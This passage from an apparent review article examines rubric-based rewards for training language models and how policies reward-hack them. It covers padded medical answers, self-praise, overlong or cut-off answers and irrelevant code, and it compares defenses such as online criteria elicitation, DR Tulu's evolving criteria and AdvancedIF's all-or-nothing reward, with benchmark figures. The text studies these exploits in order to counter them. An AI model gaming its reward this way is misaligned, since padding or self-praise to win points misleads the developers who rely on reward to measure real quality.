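RubricArmor's leads are modest but consistent, and the length adjustment makes it less likely that longer answers explain them. They are only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers did not measure how often the policies exploited their rubrics. The runs may also have been too short for hacking to develop. Three passes through 2,000 requests in batches of 128 come to about 47 updates. The medical policy in *Rubric Dropout* improved for about 240 steps before it declined, though steps in different experiments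 aren't strictly comparable.

Only responses that get full marks count as attacks, so exploits that earn partial credit go untested. A solution with four sound steps and a wrong result fails the criterion for the result, so it doesn't count, although a weighted sum would still give it 0.8. Padding that raises a medical answer from a quarter of the points to a third doesn't count either. The reward in these runs was still the share of criteria met, so both exploits would still earn reward.

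### Adding criteria as the policy changes

An attacker working before training has to guess what habits a policy will develop, while other methods write new criteria from the policy's own answers. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric rewards any mention of limewater turning milky and an answer loses nothing by adding an irrelevant remark about solubility. At each training step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each pairing one from the current policy with one from an earlier version, and turns the differences into criteria. Its prompt includes an instruction to watch for reward hacking.

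Compared with fixed rubrics written by human annotators, this method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0%. After adjusting for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the gain seems to have come with longer answers. *Eat Your Precision* found the same weakness when testing the method on medical questions.

| Medical policy | Points covered | Faults avoided | Wins against untrained model | Length in characters |
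|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6% | 40.4% | – | 2,432 |
| Fixed rubric | 35.7% | 37.2% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Criteria added during training | 38.7% | 36.9% | 10.6% | 8,736 |

"Faults avoided" is the share of absence-based criteria that the answers met. The new criteria helped the policy cover more but did not make it better at avoiding faults.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. During training, GPT-4.1 read each group of answers and wrote criteria for new strengths and for faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word. In a small demonstration with one question, which asked for a survey article, some answers contained Python code. GPT-4.1 added a criterion against irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer. In the main experiment, removing the evolving criteria lowered average benchmark scores by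 up to 2 points. This effect is modest, and the comparison does not show how much of it is due to reward hacking.

DR Tulu keeps the new criteria on which the answers in a group differ most and deletes any on which they all score the same. This suits GRPO, but once every answer in a group is padded, a criterion against padding no longer separates them, and the program deletes it. The method therefore has to penalize a flaw before it appears in every answer.

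### Fixed criteria against known tricks

A developer who knows about an exploit can add a criterion that forbids it. Besides its rule against self-praise, *AdvancedIF* added a criterion to every rubric requiring a complete answer with no cut-off last sentence. When the researchers removed both criteria, the policy again tended to write self-praise or overlong answers. They give examples of this but don't report how often it happened.

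Two general criteria of this kind barely helped in *Eat Your Precision*, and the difference may lie in how the points combine. *AdvancedIF* gives a reward of 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so one line of self-praise can reduce the reward to 0. In a weighted sum of 30 equal criteria, the same line takes away 3% of the reward, and a policy can make up the loss by covering one more point. Training with the all-or-nothing reward also gave a better benchmark score than rewarding the share of criteria met (58.1 against 53.6), though the benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion.
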